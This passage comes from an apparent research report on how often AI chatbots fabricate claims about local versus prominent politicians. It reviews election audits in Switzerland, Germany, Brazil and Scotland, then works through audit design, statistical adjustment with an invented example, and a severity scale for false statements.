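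Precision was still lower for the ministers in every row, by 2 to 6 points. A rough calculation suggests that in some settings the agents made nearly the same number of false statements about both groups but fewer true ones about the ministers. For every 100 facts in the record, Grok with Wikipedia made about 79 statements about Americans, of which 8.7 were wrong, and 71 about ministers, of which 9.1 were wrong. Qwen-3 80B made 9.1 wrong statements about Americans and 9.3 about ministers. In some other settings the difference was bigger, at up to about 3 extra false statements per 100 facts.

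The benchmark also tested the models without search. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored 0.251 on Americans and 0.192 on ministers, a drop of 24%. With search and only the name to start from, the drop was 8%. Search greatly improved scores for both groups and narrowed the relative gap for all four models. For the three models other than Gemini, however, the absolute gap widened, and for Grok it doubled from about 3 points to nearly 6.

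In a further experiment, the models wrote biographies from passages that Grok had already collected, without searching for themselves. Qwen-3 80B's gap fell from 10 points to 2, and Gemini's score was slightly higher for the ministers. This suggests that these models read foreign evidence fairly well but have more trouble finding it. *PolitNuggets* emphasizes reading more. It found that the models whose performance fell most on non-English passages also did worst on the ministers, but this is weak evidence because it covers only four models.

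The benchmark's method of building its record could hide part of the gap. If every agent missed a gazette in Hungarian, the facts in it never entered the record, and no agent lost marks for missing them. This probably inflates the scores for ministers more than those for Americans. The judge also checked statements against the passages the agent had saved, so it could accept an error from a newspaper article or a fact about a namesake. In a separate check of 2,243 accepted facts with a different search service, 82 (3.7%) were false. Human annotators regraded 40 biographies, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.87.

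The bigger problem is that the two groups differ in office as well as country, which matching by office avoids. A minister may have served for 18 months under a government that fell decades ago, whereas Congress publishes detailed records of its members. WhoGov also goes back to 1966, so some of the ministers probably left office before their countries' newspapers were online. The result therefore can't be attributed to nationality alone. The test also used the cheaper models available in autumn 2025, and stronger agents may do better.

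### Bing Chat and the elections of 2023

*PolitNuggets* used an agent built for research, whereas election audits test the products voters use and usually include questions about candidates. In the first large audit, *Generative AI and elections* (2023), the research organisations AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics questioned Microsoft's Bing Chat, a GPT-4 chatbot with web search, about the 2023 elections in Switzerland and the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. The audit is now mainly of historical interest, but its published counts are unusually detailed.

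They collected 5,759 conversations between August and October 2023, and 13 people who knew the languages and local politics graded 1,374 of the answers. Of these, 31% contained a factual error, 39% were evasive and 30% were accurate. "Evasive" is broader than abstention as defined here, because it includes answers with a warning that the information might be incomplete. These are the results by language, with an extra column for the share of errors once the evasive answers are left out:

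| Language | Answers | Accurate | Evasive | With errors | Errors, leaving out evasive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% | 57% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% | 56% |
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 28% |

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics conclude that the chatbot performed worse in languages other than English. French answers contained errors far less often than German ones, but only because the chatbot evaded more questions in French. When it answered directly, it was wrong more than half the time in both languages.

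The comparison between languages has a flaw, though. The researchers asked questions in French only about Switzerland, and in German and English about all three elections. The report gives totals by election as well as by language, so subtracting the French answers from the Swiss total leaves the Swiss answers in German and English:

| | Answers | Accurate | Evasive | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
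| Switzerland, in French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% |
| Switzerland, in German or English | 421 | 16% | 46% | 37% |
| Bavaria and Hesse, in German or English | 630 | 46% | 25% | 30% |

Within Switzerland, the French answers were slightly more accurate than the others, so the low French score in the first table seems to come from the Swiss election and have little to do with the language. The Swiss answers in German and English were just as poor, which counts against AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' suggestion that the many evasive French answers explain Switzerland's poor result. English's advantage could also come partly from which elections the questions covered, if more of the English questions were about the German states.

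Swiss elections may have been harder for the chatbot because each canton elects its own members, and it kept mixing up candidates, cantons and parties. When asked for candidates of the Swiss People's Party, it once listed only those from Aargau, the first canton alphabetically. The audit doesn't compare candidates by how well known they are, but a voter asking about one canton's list is probably asking about local public figures.

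The chatbot's most serious false answers were about scandals. It claimed that a Swiss member of parliament had taken money from a lobby group funded by pharmaceutical companies to promote the legalisation of cannabis products. When asked why a named politician faced corruption allegations, it invented a controversy more than half the time. When the researchers repeated a question, it never invented the same story twice. An inaccurate source page is therefore an unlikely explanation, because it would tend to produce the same story each time.

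Many of the false answers cited respectable sources. The Swiss public broadcaster SRF appeared as a source in 39% of the incorrect answers, although its own information was right. Some answers gave poll figures that differed from those on the page they linked to. A voter who saw the link but didn't open it would have had more reason to believe the answer than if the chatbot hadn't searched.

The researchers told Microsoft about some of the errors and tested Bing Chat again after the elections. Its answers about polls had improved, but it still invented stories in response to two of three questions about corruption. It now also repeatedly cited AlgorithmWatch's press release about the chatbot's errors.

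### The German state elections of 2024

AlgorithmWatch returned to the subject in 2024 with far more data. *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* (Marsh, 2024) describes the first stage, in which AlgorithmWatch asked the models 512 questions about the elections in Thuringia, Saxony and Brandenburg many times a day and collected 107,021 answers in two weeks. Other studies could usefully copy its separate grading category for harmful answers, such as invented scandals.

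AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* gives the project's final results. By then the project had 817 questions. Microsoft's Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat, made clear factual errors in about 5% to 10% of the questions it answered, and 93% of its answers included links. OpenAI's GPT-4o was inaccurate about 14% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 about 30%. Google's Gemini was inaccurate 45% of the time before the first two elections and 60% before the third.

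Search may not explain Copilot's better score, even though the other models gave links in fewer than 6% of their answers. The researchers used the Copilot chatbot itself but reached the other models through APIs, the interfaces that programmers use. Copilot also blocked many questions, about 35% in August and about 80% later, and the ones it answered may have been easier.

The Gemini figures, which came from the API, are weak evidence of what voters saw. Google objected that people normally use Gemini through its app or website, where the answers couldn't be reproduced, and AlgorithmWatch agrees that the chatbot was extremely effective at blocking questions about elections. Reporting only the API results would have suggested a large problem that ordinary users didn't have.

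Copilot's safeguards blocked about 80% of questions about election procedures, but sometimes only 2% of those about parties or candidates. AlgorithmWatch found that the models stretched limited information about some candidates into plausible but false answers, and merged several people with the same name into one. The tests were in German, which has plenty of text online, so these errors could be due to a shortage of text about the candidates, but not to a shortage of text in the language.

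### Brazil in 2026

Brazil's 2026 election produced several audits in Portuguese. Ekō, an international campaign group, put 25 questions to four chatbots between 24 June and 1 July. The topics included voting rules, candidates, conspiracy theories and election news, and the researchers checked the answers against the law, court decisions, official information and press reports. Lopes (2026), in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*, gives the shares of answers that were partly or completely wrong:

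| Chatbot | Wrong or partly wrong |
|---|---|
| Meta AI | 24% |
| ChatGPT | 12% |
| Grok | 12% |
| Gemini | 8% |

Even the weakest of the four chatbots therefore answered most questions correctly. The list had only 25 questions, so 8% is two questions and 24% is six. The errors Lopes describes were about matters such as deadlines and the rights of voters and candidates, not politicians' lives.

ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) describes the first round of the audit that later found more errors about candidates for governor than for president. In March, the researchers asked each of seven chatbots 13 questions. Perplexity had the highest share of hallucinations, at 15% (two answers, if each question was asked once), even though 92% of its answers cited news outlets or polls. One of its false claims was that Brazil would have no presidential election in 2026. DeepSeek listed a civil-society organisation,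 the Frente pela Vida, as a presidential candidate.

ITS Rio's definition of hallucination is wider than this report's. When Meta AI replied that it had found no information on this year's presidential candidates in its latest sources, ITS Rio counted the reply as a hallucination because the chatbot hadn't recognised that the current year was 2026. Under this report's definitions, the reply would be an abstention, though not a very useful one.

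In the second round, in May, the chatbots hallucinated in 4% of answers. ITS Rio's second *Boca de IA* report (2026) says that none of these errors was as serious as those in March. Its examples are of outdated information. DeepSeek gave a former party as the current one for Ronaldo Caiado, a presidential hopeful, and so did Perplexity for Daniel Santos, a politician in the state of Pará. Search should be good at preventing such errors, but only if the chatbot finds a recent page and uses it instead of older ones.

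The share of answers citing news outlets or polls rose from 55% to 75% between the rounds, and the share citing official sources rose from 12% to 30%. Some of the sources were poor. Perplexity cited Polymarket, a foreign betting site, and Meta AI cited social media posts. ChatGPT's list of presidential candidates relied partly on a site called Condor Contabilidade ("Condor Accounting").

Neither Ekō's results nor ITS Rio's show how chatbots treat someone like the deputy. ITS Rio asked who the candidates for president were and who would make the best governor, without naming anybody, so the chatbots could answer with any names, and they mostly gave famous ones. Few chatbots mentioned presidential hopefuls with little support in the polls, such as Samara Martins and Rui Costa Pimenta. When AFP tested chatbots for *Chatbots at the ballot box*, ChatGPT listed Tarcísio de Freitas, the governor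 of São Paulo, Brazil's most populous state, among the best candidates. A chatbot can avoid false statements about obscure politicians by leaving them out, but it can't do that when a voter asks about one by name.

Other Brazilian studies looked at chatbots' influence on voters. Mori (2026), in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*, reports that InternetLab, a research centre, found chatbots reinforcing distrust in the electoral system. Panho (2026), in *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor*, covers a much larger survey, with 18,360 answers, which mainly found that the chatbots suggested candidates. Both are problems, but a chatbot can recommend a candidate without saying anything false about her.

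Brazil's electoral court also barred chatbots from ranking or recommending candidates, even when a user asks, so some refusals may be due to that rule rather than missing knowledge. A question about what the deputy did before entering politics should avoid the problem, since answering it requires no opinion of her.

### Scotland and other English-speaking comparisons

A test in Scotland casts doubt on whether a weakness in Portuguese explains why about one voter in eight got a wrong answer in the Brazilian audits. Demos' *Electoral Hallucinations* tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika before the 2026 Scottish election. Researchers asked each service 75 questions about three real constituencies on 27 March, according to Robinson in *The New Election Threat*.

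Factual errors appeared in 34.1% of the responses. About a quarter of all responses were partly wrong and 8.75% were entirely wrong, while 55.6% were entirely accurate. Local Government Lawyer lists some of the errors, including the wrong election date, a candidate who didn't exist, and invented expenses and nepotism scandals. Bing Chat made the same kinds of error about Switzerland, but these were in English and about a country with a large English-language press.

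The Scottish error rate is higher than that of any chatbot in Ekō's test, and well over twice those chatbots' average of 14%. That doesn't mean chatbots serve Brazilians better, because the Scottish questions were about individual constituencies, while the Brazilian ones were largely about national rules and well-known candidates. Demos also tested Replika, which people mainly use for companionship. Still, the comparison shows that local questions in English can produce more errors than national questions in Portuguese.

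Other tests in English had similar results. For the BBC's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*, journalists in Wales asked chatbots who was standing in the May 2026 election. Gemini's answers included a politician who had died and a candidate from another constituency, and many of the chatbots' lists were incomplete. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a review of 3,000 voter guides that chatbots wrote for the United States midterm elections. The chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%.

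So chatbots can also give inaccurate answers about local candidates in English-speaking countries. But none of these audits can show that the error rates are equal, because nobody asked the same chatbots matching questions about equally obscure candidates in two countries in the same week.

These audits also leave out most of the languages where search might fail more often. The audits of named politicians were in German, French and English, and the Brazilian ones were in Portuguese. A candidate in Bihar or western Kenya may have most of her coverage in Hindi or Swahili, on pages that a search engine ranks poorly, or on the radio, where a chatbot can't find it. Results from Hesse or São Paulo are therefore a poor guide to how accurately a chatbot would answer questions about her.

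Tests of voting procedure cover the widest range of languages. Democracy Reporting International's *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* tested chatbots with five questions about the 2024 European elections in ten languages, including Portuguese, Lithuanian and Greek. *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, the group's later study of Germany, reports that accuracy in its European tests varied greatly between languages and that the chatbots often gave broken links or wrong sources. A repeat in Tunisia also found them unreliable. These results may not apply to local public figures, because official websites in every one of these countries publish the rules for registering by post but may not describe a deputy's career.

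### What an audit has to record

A chatbot with search may give a different answer tomorrow because the company has changed the model, a newspaper has published something new or the search engine has reordered its results. Anyone checking the audit later will therefore depend on the researchers' records, whereas a closed-book test of an open model can be repeated years later with the same result.

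Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots before the United States midterms. The study found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Overall, 13.9% of answers about voting arrangements were wrong or out of date, but the rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. If one study tested Claude in the United States and another tested ChatGPT in Brazil, the difference between the chatbots could easily exceed any difference between the countries.

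The researchers should record the date and time of every question and the model version, if the product shows one, because companies replace the model behind a product without changing its name. In March, Meta AI blocked ITS Rio's election questions and ranked no candidates. Meta switched to a new family of models in April, and in May Meta AI ranked candidates in every answer. The researchers should also note whether they used the app or the API, since the Gemini results in Germany differed between the two.

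Location and settings can change the search results and the answer. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics connected through Swiss and German internet addresses and set the language and country to match a local voter's. They kept Bing Chat on its default "Balanced" style. Microsoft later recommended the "Precise" style for sensitive topics, but most voters probably used the default. A researcher asking about the deputy should connect from the deputy's state, because a search from London might rank English pages above the regional press.

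ITS Rio opened a new free account on each platform and asked every question in a new conversation. Ekō instead tested chatbots using three fictional voters, one right-wing, one progressive and one neutral, and some answers changed with the voter's politics. An audit that uses a single blank account won't detect whether a chatbot tells a deputy's opponents something different about her from what it tells her supporters.

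Asking a question only once can also mislead. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Bing Chat 13 times in German which candidates were running in Hesse. On 21 August, it named two outdated candidates. Three days later it answered correctly, and a week after that it gave different outdated names. It was right only about a fifth of the time, although the correct list was available from the start.

Repetition matters most for rare but serious errors. If a chatbot invents a scandal about the deputy in one answer out of 20, a researcher who asks once has a 5% chance of seeing it. Asking 20 times raises the chance to 64%:

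chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Demos found two invented scandals in a single day of testing, and more runs might have found others. One answer without fabrications therefore does not show that a chatbot won't invent claims about a particular politician, which may matter if she later sues the company.

Repeated answers to one question aren't as informative as answers to different questions, however. Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions ten times each, and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5. The 1,000 answers then give about as much information about the overall error rate as 180 different questions asked once:

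effective number of answers = 1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 182

AlgorithmWatch's 107,021 answers came from 512 questions. They are very good evidence of how consistent the models were on those questions, but much weaker evidence about the thousands of others voters might have asked.

Finally, the researcher should save the search query, if the product shows it, and a copy of every page the chatbot cites, because a link that supports a claim today may not do so in a month. It also helps to record the type of each link. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, on the 2024 British election, distinguishes links to a page that clearly relates to the claim from generic links to a website. Readers can't check a claim against a generic link, such as one to the home page of the deputy's regional newspaper, even though it looks like a source.

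Once the pages are saved, researchers can sort each false statement about the deputy into one of five groups: the cited page contains the same error, the page has different information and the chatbot misread it, the page is about a namesake, the page doesn't mention the deputy, or the chatbot cited nothing. If most errors about Brazilian deputies fall into the last two groups and most errors about Ohio representatives are misreadings, the chatbot is probably failing to find the Portuguese pages and guessing.

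## Working out what causes a gap

Suppose a researcher picks 200 Brazilian state deputies and 200 American state legislators at random and asks a chatbot ten questions about each, in Portuguese about the Brazilians and in English about the Americans. Suppose also that the graders can tell fabrications from ordinary errors. In this invented audit, the chatbot fabricates something in 18% of its answers about the Brazilians and 9% of its answers about the Americans. The 9-point gap could come from the language of the questions, the country, or the amount of documentation about each group.

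### Giving both groups the same documentation

The researcher splits each group into well-documented and poorly documented people, using the documentation score:

| | Brazilian deputies | US legislators |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications, well documented | 6% | 5% |
| Fabrications, poorly documented | 21% | 17% |
| Share of the group that is poorly documented | 80% | 33% |
| Fabrications, whole group | 18% | 9% |

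The last row follows from the other three:

deputies = (0.2 × 6%) + (0.8 × 21%) = 18%

Americans = (2/3 × 5%) + (1/3 × 17%) = 9%

The chatbot does only slightly worse on a deputy than on an American with similar documentation. Most of the gap arises because so many more of the deputies are poorly documented. To see how much, the researcher can work out what each rate would be if half of each group were poorly documented:

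deputies = (6% + 21%) ÷ 2 = 13.5%

Americans = (5% + 17%) ÷ 2 = 11%

The gap shrinks from 9 points to 2.5. Epidemiologists call this method direct standardisation and use it to compare death rates between countries with older and younger populations. According to *Age Standardization in Health Statistics*, Mitsuo Segi proposed a standard population for comparing cancer statistics in 1960, using data from 46 countries.

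Nobody has proposed a standard mix of politicians, and the choice of mix changes the size of the gap. The gap would be 3.4 points if both groups had the deputies' mix and 2 points if both had the Americans' mix. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) show that this choice can reverse a conclusion. They compared deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of intensive-care records. Even with a simple linear model, changing the reference group reversed the sign of part of the result in 27 subsets, though only two reversals were statistically significant. They recommend reporting the result with each group as the reference.

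In the invented audit, the deputies have the higher rate in both rows, so no mix can reverse the sign of the gap. But if the rate for well-documented deputies were 2% instead of 6%, the adjusted gap would be 2.6 points against the deputies with their own mix and 0.7 points in their favour with the Americans' mix. In that case the researcher should report the two rows separately rather than summarise them in one number.

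The raw gap can also be in the wrong direction. If the rates in the table stayed the same but only 20% of the deputies and 80% of the Americans were poorly documented, the overall rates would be 9% for the deputies and 14.6% for the Americans. The chatbot would look better on the deputies even though it did worse on them at both levels of documentation. This is Simpson's paradox, which *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) describes as a hazard in medical studies.

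Two bands are crude, though, so some of the remaining 2.5 points could come from documentation. For example, the poorly documented deputies might average 20 independent texts each and the poorly documented Americans 80. If fabrications fall by 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in text, that difference alone would produce the 4-point gap between them. Narrower bands would help, as would using the score itself in a regression.

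### Who needs which figure

The raw rate measures how often the chatbot fabricates claims about deputies. An invented charge harms a deputy no less because the chatbot would have invented nearly as many about an equally obscure American.

The adjusted rate is more useful to a developer deciding what to fix. If the developer removed the country difference completely, so that the chatbot did as well on deputies as on Americans with the same documentation, the deputies' rate would fall to 14.6%, still leaving a gap of 5.6 points. If the developer instead halved the fabrication rate for poorly documented people everywhere, perhaps by training the model to abstain more often, the deputies' rate would fall to 9.6% and the Americans' to 6.2%, leaving a gap of 3.4 points. The second change would therefore help Brazilian deputies more, even though it isn't specific to Brazil.

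Medical researchers have used adjusted gaps in this way. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* describes a study of Black and white patients after emergency surgery in which adjusting for the hospital substantially reduced the racial gap in outcomes. This suggested that improving particular hospitals might do a lot of good, though Black patients were still doing no better than the raw figures showed.

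The percentages of a gap attributed to each cause don't have to add up to 100. Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, estimated that equalising childhood socioeconomic status would remove 26% of the wage gap between Black and white men in the United States, equalising test scores 66%, and equalising both 74%. The two causes overlap because childhood circumstances affect test scores. Language and documentation probably overlap too, since a deputy whose coverage is all in Portuguese has less text that a model can use in English.

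### Whether to adjust for documentation at all

One objection to adjusting for documentation is that if having little written about you is part of being local, a comparison of equally documented people no longer measures the effect of being local. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) makes a general version of this argument, with Catholicism as an example. If attending Mass and believing in the sacraments are what make someone Catholic, a study that holds them constant risks changing what "Catholic" means.

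I think the argument is weaker here, because being local and being poorly documented are separable.

Whether a public figure counts as local depends on where the coverage appears. A television presenter in Recife could be the subject of thousands of articles in Portuguese and none in any other language. A fifth of the deputies in the invented audit are well documented and still local, so researchers can compare equally documented figures without changing who counts as local.

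The objection is stronger when developers are partly responsible for the shortage of text. If a developer collects a smaller share of the Brazilian articles than of the American ones, adjusting for the amount of text in its training data will hide the effect of that difference and make the developer look blameless. If researchers adjust for newspaper coverage instead, the gap will still include that effect.

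*A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) describes a distinction from health research between "allowable" characteristics, which are acceptable to adjust for, and "non-allowable" ones, which would be inequitable to adjust for. When judging whether a developer serves Brazilians fairly, it seems allowable to adjust for the number of articles journalists wrote, but not for the share of them the developer collected. When finding out how a model works, it makes sense to adjust for both.

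Invented politicians avoid the dispute, because their documentation is zero whatever country the question names.

### What chance could explain

The audit has 2,000 answers about each group, but the ten answers about one person are correlated, like repeated answers to one question. With a correlation of 0.3, the same correction gives:

design effect = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

effective number of answers = 2,000 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 540

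The standard error of the raw gap is then:

√((0.18 × 0.82 + 0.09 × 0.91) ÷ 540) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

The 9-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 13 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The adjusted gap of 2.5 points has a standard error of about 2.1 points, allowing for the fact that only 40 of the deputies are well documented. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 7 points, so the data are compatible with no gap. Treating all the answers as independent would give a standard error of 1.1 points and make the adjusted gap wrongly appear statistically significant.

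This mistake can make standard errors much too small in real evaluations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to statistics for testing language models, recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for related questions. On MGSM, a set of maths problems that each appear in several languages, the standard error was 1.62 points with clustering and 0.86 without. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the unclustered one.

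In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four chatbots to recommend estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers in several European countries. He asked nine questions in both English and the local language, and the chatbots named a person in 36.7% of the English answers and 15.6% of the local-language ones. Even this 21-point difference was not statistically significant after he allowed for clustering (p = 0.074), because it rested on only nine pairs of questions.

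The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and measured values vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project and 0.74 for maths problems built from the same template. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test about industrial maintenance, the correlation was about 0.9. The researcher should estimate it in a small pilot. Qiu piloted 15 of the original maths questions and predicted that concentrating 100 problems on ten templates would make scores 3.49 times as variable, close to the measured figure of 3.52.

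To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.5 points at the usual 5% significance level, the audit would need this many independent answers per group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.135 × 0.865 + 0.11 × 0.89) ÷ 0.025² ≈ 2,700

The design effect of 3.7 raises the required sample to about 10,000 answers per group, or 1,000 people with ten questions about each. A group that size would include nearly every state deputy in Brazil, so the researcher might have to add former deputies and city councillors. Asking 100 questions about each person would only reduce the number needed to about 830 people per group.

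### Separating language from country

The 2.5 points that remain after the adjustment mix two things, because the researcher asked about the deputies in Portuguese and the Americans in English. The crossed design separates them. Suppose it gives these results, still with half of each group poorly documented, in an audit large enough to measure them:

| | Asked in Portuguese | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
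| Brazilian deputies | 13.5% | 14.5% |
| US legislators | 14% | 11% |

The rate is 1.5 points higher for the deputies than for the Americans when averaged over both languages, and 1 point higher in Portuguese than in English when averaged over both groups. These two differences add up to the 2.5-point gap. The chatbot also does better on each group in that group's home language, by 1 point for the deputies and 3 for the Americans.

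A regression estimates all of this at once and can use the documentation score itself in place of two bands:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b·H + c·P + d·(H × P) + e·D + person + question

Here p is the probability that an answer contains a fabrication. H is 1 if the person's home language is Portuguese and 0 if it is English. P is 1 if the question is in Portuguese and 0 if it is in English. D is the documentation score. The last two terms account for some people and questions being harder than others, and the person term also accounts for the clustering.

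In words, b compares deputies with Americans when the questions are in English, and c compares Portuguese with English questions about Americans. The interaction, d, is the extra change when both the question and the home language are Portuguese. If d is negative, asking in the home language reduces fabrication. The table gives the same pattern in percentage points:

rate = 11 + 3.5·H + 3·P − 4·(H × P)

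With only two countries, H can't separate the effect of having Portuguese as a home language from the effect of being Brazilian. The researcher could add members of the regional assemblies of the Azores and Madeira, who are Portuguese, and members of the Scottish Parliament. If the chatbot does as badly on the Azoreans as on equally documented Brazilians, the home language is a more likely explanation than anything specific to Brazil.

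The effect of the prompt language is easier to measure than the effect of the country, because each person appears in prompts in both languages. By Miller's formula for paired data, if fabrication rates in the two languages have a correlation of 0.75 across people, the standard error of the difference is half what it would be with a separate group of people for each language.

The results should also be broken down by model. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), a study of moral judgements in English and Chinese, found that the language of a story had almost no effect on average. Some models were more lenient with Chinese stories and others were harsher, so the differences cancelled out.

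Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, ran a similar regression on real data. They asked 11 models in 12 languages about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries, and recorded which rival inventors each answer named. When asked who invented the aeroplane, the models named Alberto Santos-Dumont, the Brazilian aviation pioneer, in 81% of answers in Portuguese and 66% of answers in other languages. Overall, asking in the language associated with an inventor raised the odds of the model naming him by 80%. The models named famous English-speaking inventors almost every time in every language.

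Guey and colleagues also tested whether documentation explained this effect. When they controlled for the size of the inventor's Wikipedia article in the language of the question, the odds ratio for a matching language fell only from 1.59 to 1.50. This suggests that the amount of text about someone doesn't fully explain the effect, although the size of one encyclopedia article is a rough measure. The study examined whom models leave out, so it doesn't show that they fabricate less in the home language.

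Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, got a different result when their questions named the subject. They asked 36 models about particular people, products and other subjects, and counted a subject as recognised only if the model gave a specific, correct fact that wasn't in the question. Switching from English to Chinese on 240 subjects changed no group's recognition rate by more than 4 percentage points. The language of a question may affect whether a model comes up with Santos-Dumont's name, but not whether it can recall facts about him once the question names him. Questions about a deputy usually name her, so Li and Shi's result is probably more relevant to her case.

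Li and Shi's comparison of countries shows why adjustment matters. On average, 64% of the models recognised a computer scientist at an American university, compared with 33% for China and 26% for India. They attribute this to the larger amount of English text about researchers in the United States. But they didn't match researchers in different countries on citations, so the gaps are unadjusted, like the 9-point gap in the invented audit, and could partly reflect how prominent the researchers are.

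### False gaps to rule out

An audit can show a gap even if the chatbot is equally reliable about both groups, because of grader error, differences in answer length, the training cut-off or bad translation.

Adding more AI graders can't replace checks by native speakers for finding grader error. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI graders from seven model families and found they shared so many mistakes that together they were worth only about two independent graders.

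Answer length alone could produce nearly the whole 9-point gap. Suppose every statement the chatbot makes has a 2% chance of being a fabrication, whoever it is about. An answer with five statements then has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one fabrication, and an answer with ten has an 18.3% chance. Length does vary with language. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), models prompted in English wrote about 224 more words when answering in English than in Norwegian. In an earlier version of Li and Shi's test, models wrote longer answers about people with Chinese names when asked in Chinese, and this alone made them seem to know more about those people. Counting fabrications per statement, or asking for answers of a fixed length, avoids this problem.

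The training cut-off matters if more of the facts about one group are recent. The researcher can repeat the analysis using only facts that were public at least a year before the cut-off and see whether the gap shrinks. Comparing older and newer models also helps. Li and Shi did this for two groups of little-known authors and found that recognition of the more recent group rose less with later cut-offs than recognition of established names did, so those authors were obscure for some reason other than timing.

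Bad translation is especially misleading because it can look like a home-language advantage. If the researcher writes the questions about deputies in Portuguese and those about Americans in English, only the English questions about deputies and the Portuguese questions about Americans are translations. Any errors in them will make the chatbot seem worse outside the home language and push d below zero. The researcher can check for this by translating some of the original questions about deputies into English and back, then asking them in Portuguese. If the fabrication rate rises well above 13.5%, the translations are probably causing some of the apparent advantage.

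## From false statements to damaged reputations

Every fabrication rate given so far counts a wrong birthplace and an invented conviction as one false statement each. But the deputy could lose the next election over an invented conviction, which is much more serious than an error she could ignore, like a wrong birthplace. Two countries can therefore have the same fabrication rate even if models give one country's politicians wrong birthplaces and the other's invented convictions.

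### A severity scale

One way to grade a false statement is to ask what someone who believed it would think of the person:

| Level | What a believing reader would conclude | Example about the deputy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that matters to her reputation | She was born in Olinda |
| 1 | Her career was different from her real one | She chairs the transport committee |
| 2 | She behaved badly, but not criminally | She skipped most of last year's votes |
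| 3 | Somebody has accused her of a crime | Prosecutors charged her over school-meal money |
| 4 | She committed a crime | A court convicted her of stealing it |

The level depends on what the sentence conveys. "She denies taking the school-meal money" still tells the reader that somebody accused her, so it belongs at level 3. It doesn't matter where the statement came from, so the former mayor's fraud conviction counts as level 4 when a chatbot attributes it to the deputy. Flattering falsehoods, such as a prize she never won, can mislead voters without damaging her reputation, so they belong at level 0 or 1.

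Suppose one chatbot writes: "She was born in Olinda in 1973, has a law degree, entered the assembly in 2014 and chairs the transport committee." Another writes: "She was born in Recife in 1971, won her seat in 2018 and chairs the water committee. A court convicted her of stealing money meant for school meals."

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
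| False statements at level 0 | 2 | 0 |
| False statements at level 1 | 3 | 0 |
| False statements at level 4 | 0 | 1 |

By accuracy, the second answer is far better, at 80% against 0%. The deputy would surely prefer the first.

Publishing the number of false statements at each level is more informative than combining them into a single score, because the choice of weights would decide the result. If a false statement scores the number of its level, the first answer scores 3 and the second 4, which makes them look about equally harmful. If level 1 is worth one point and each higher level is worth ten times the one below, the scores are 3 and 1,000.

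Real claims don't always fit a single level. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware judge (Adams, 2026) lists 22 statements that the activist Robby Starbuck says Google's AI made about him in 2025. One was that he had falsely claimed to have served in the military (level 2), another was that at least eight women had accused him of sexual misconduct, harassment or assault (level 3), and a third was that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment (level 4). Four of the 22 were that he had taken part in the riot at the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021. Some Americans would consider that a crime and others might admire him for it, so its level depends on the reader.

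### Whether local figures are more exposed

Far fewer people ask chatbots about a state deputy than about a United States senator, so each false statement about her should reach fewer readers. But severe false claims may be more common in answers about her, and her readers may be more likely to believe them. A simple formula combines the three:

people misled = questions asked × share of answers with a severe false claim × share of readers who believe it

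With invented numbers for one month, it could work out like this:

| | Senator | Deputy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 100,000 | 500 |
| Answers with a claim at level 3 or 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| People who read such a claim | 10 | 10 |
| Share who believe it | 10% | 60% |
| People misled | 1 | 6 |

In this example the deputy is worse off even though 200 times as many people ask about the senator. If only 50 people asked about the deputy, the model would mislead 0.6 people on average, and she would be better off than the senator. So either could be worse off, depending on figures that are mostly in the companies' private logs.

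The evidence for the three terms is uneven. It seems safe to assume that fewer people ask about deputies. Min and colleagues' results on fame give the second term some support, but the study didn't grade false statements by severity, so a model might make more mistakes about obscure people without making more accusations.

The third term rests mostly on argument. Someone who reads that a senator went to prison can find dozens of articles that would have mentioned it if it were true. Someone who reads the same claim about the deputy may find only a paywalled newspaper and an assembly web page with her office telephone number, neither of which rules the claim out. But many people in a small town know their politicians personally and would know the story was false.

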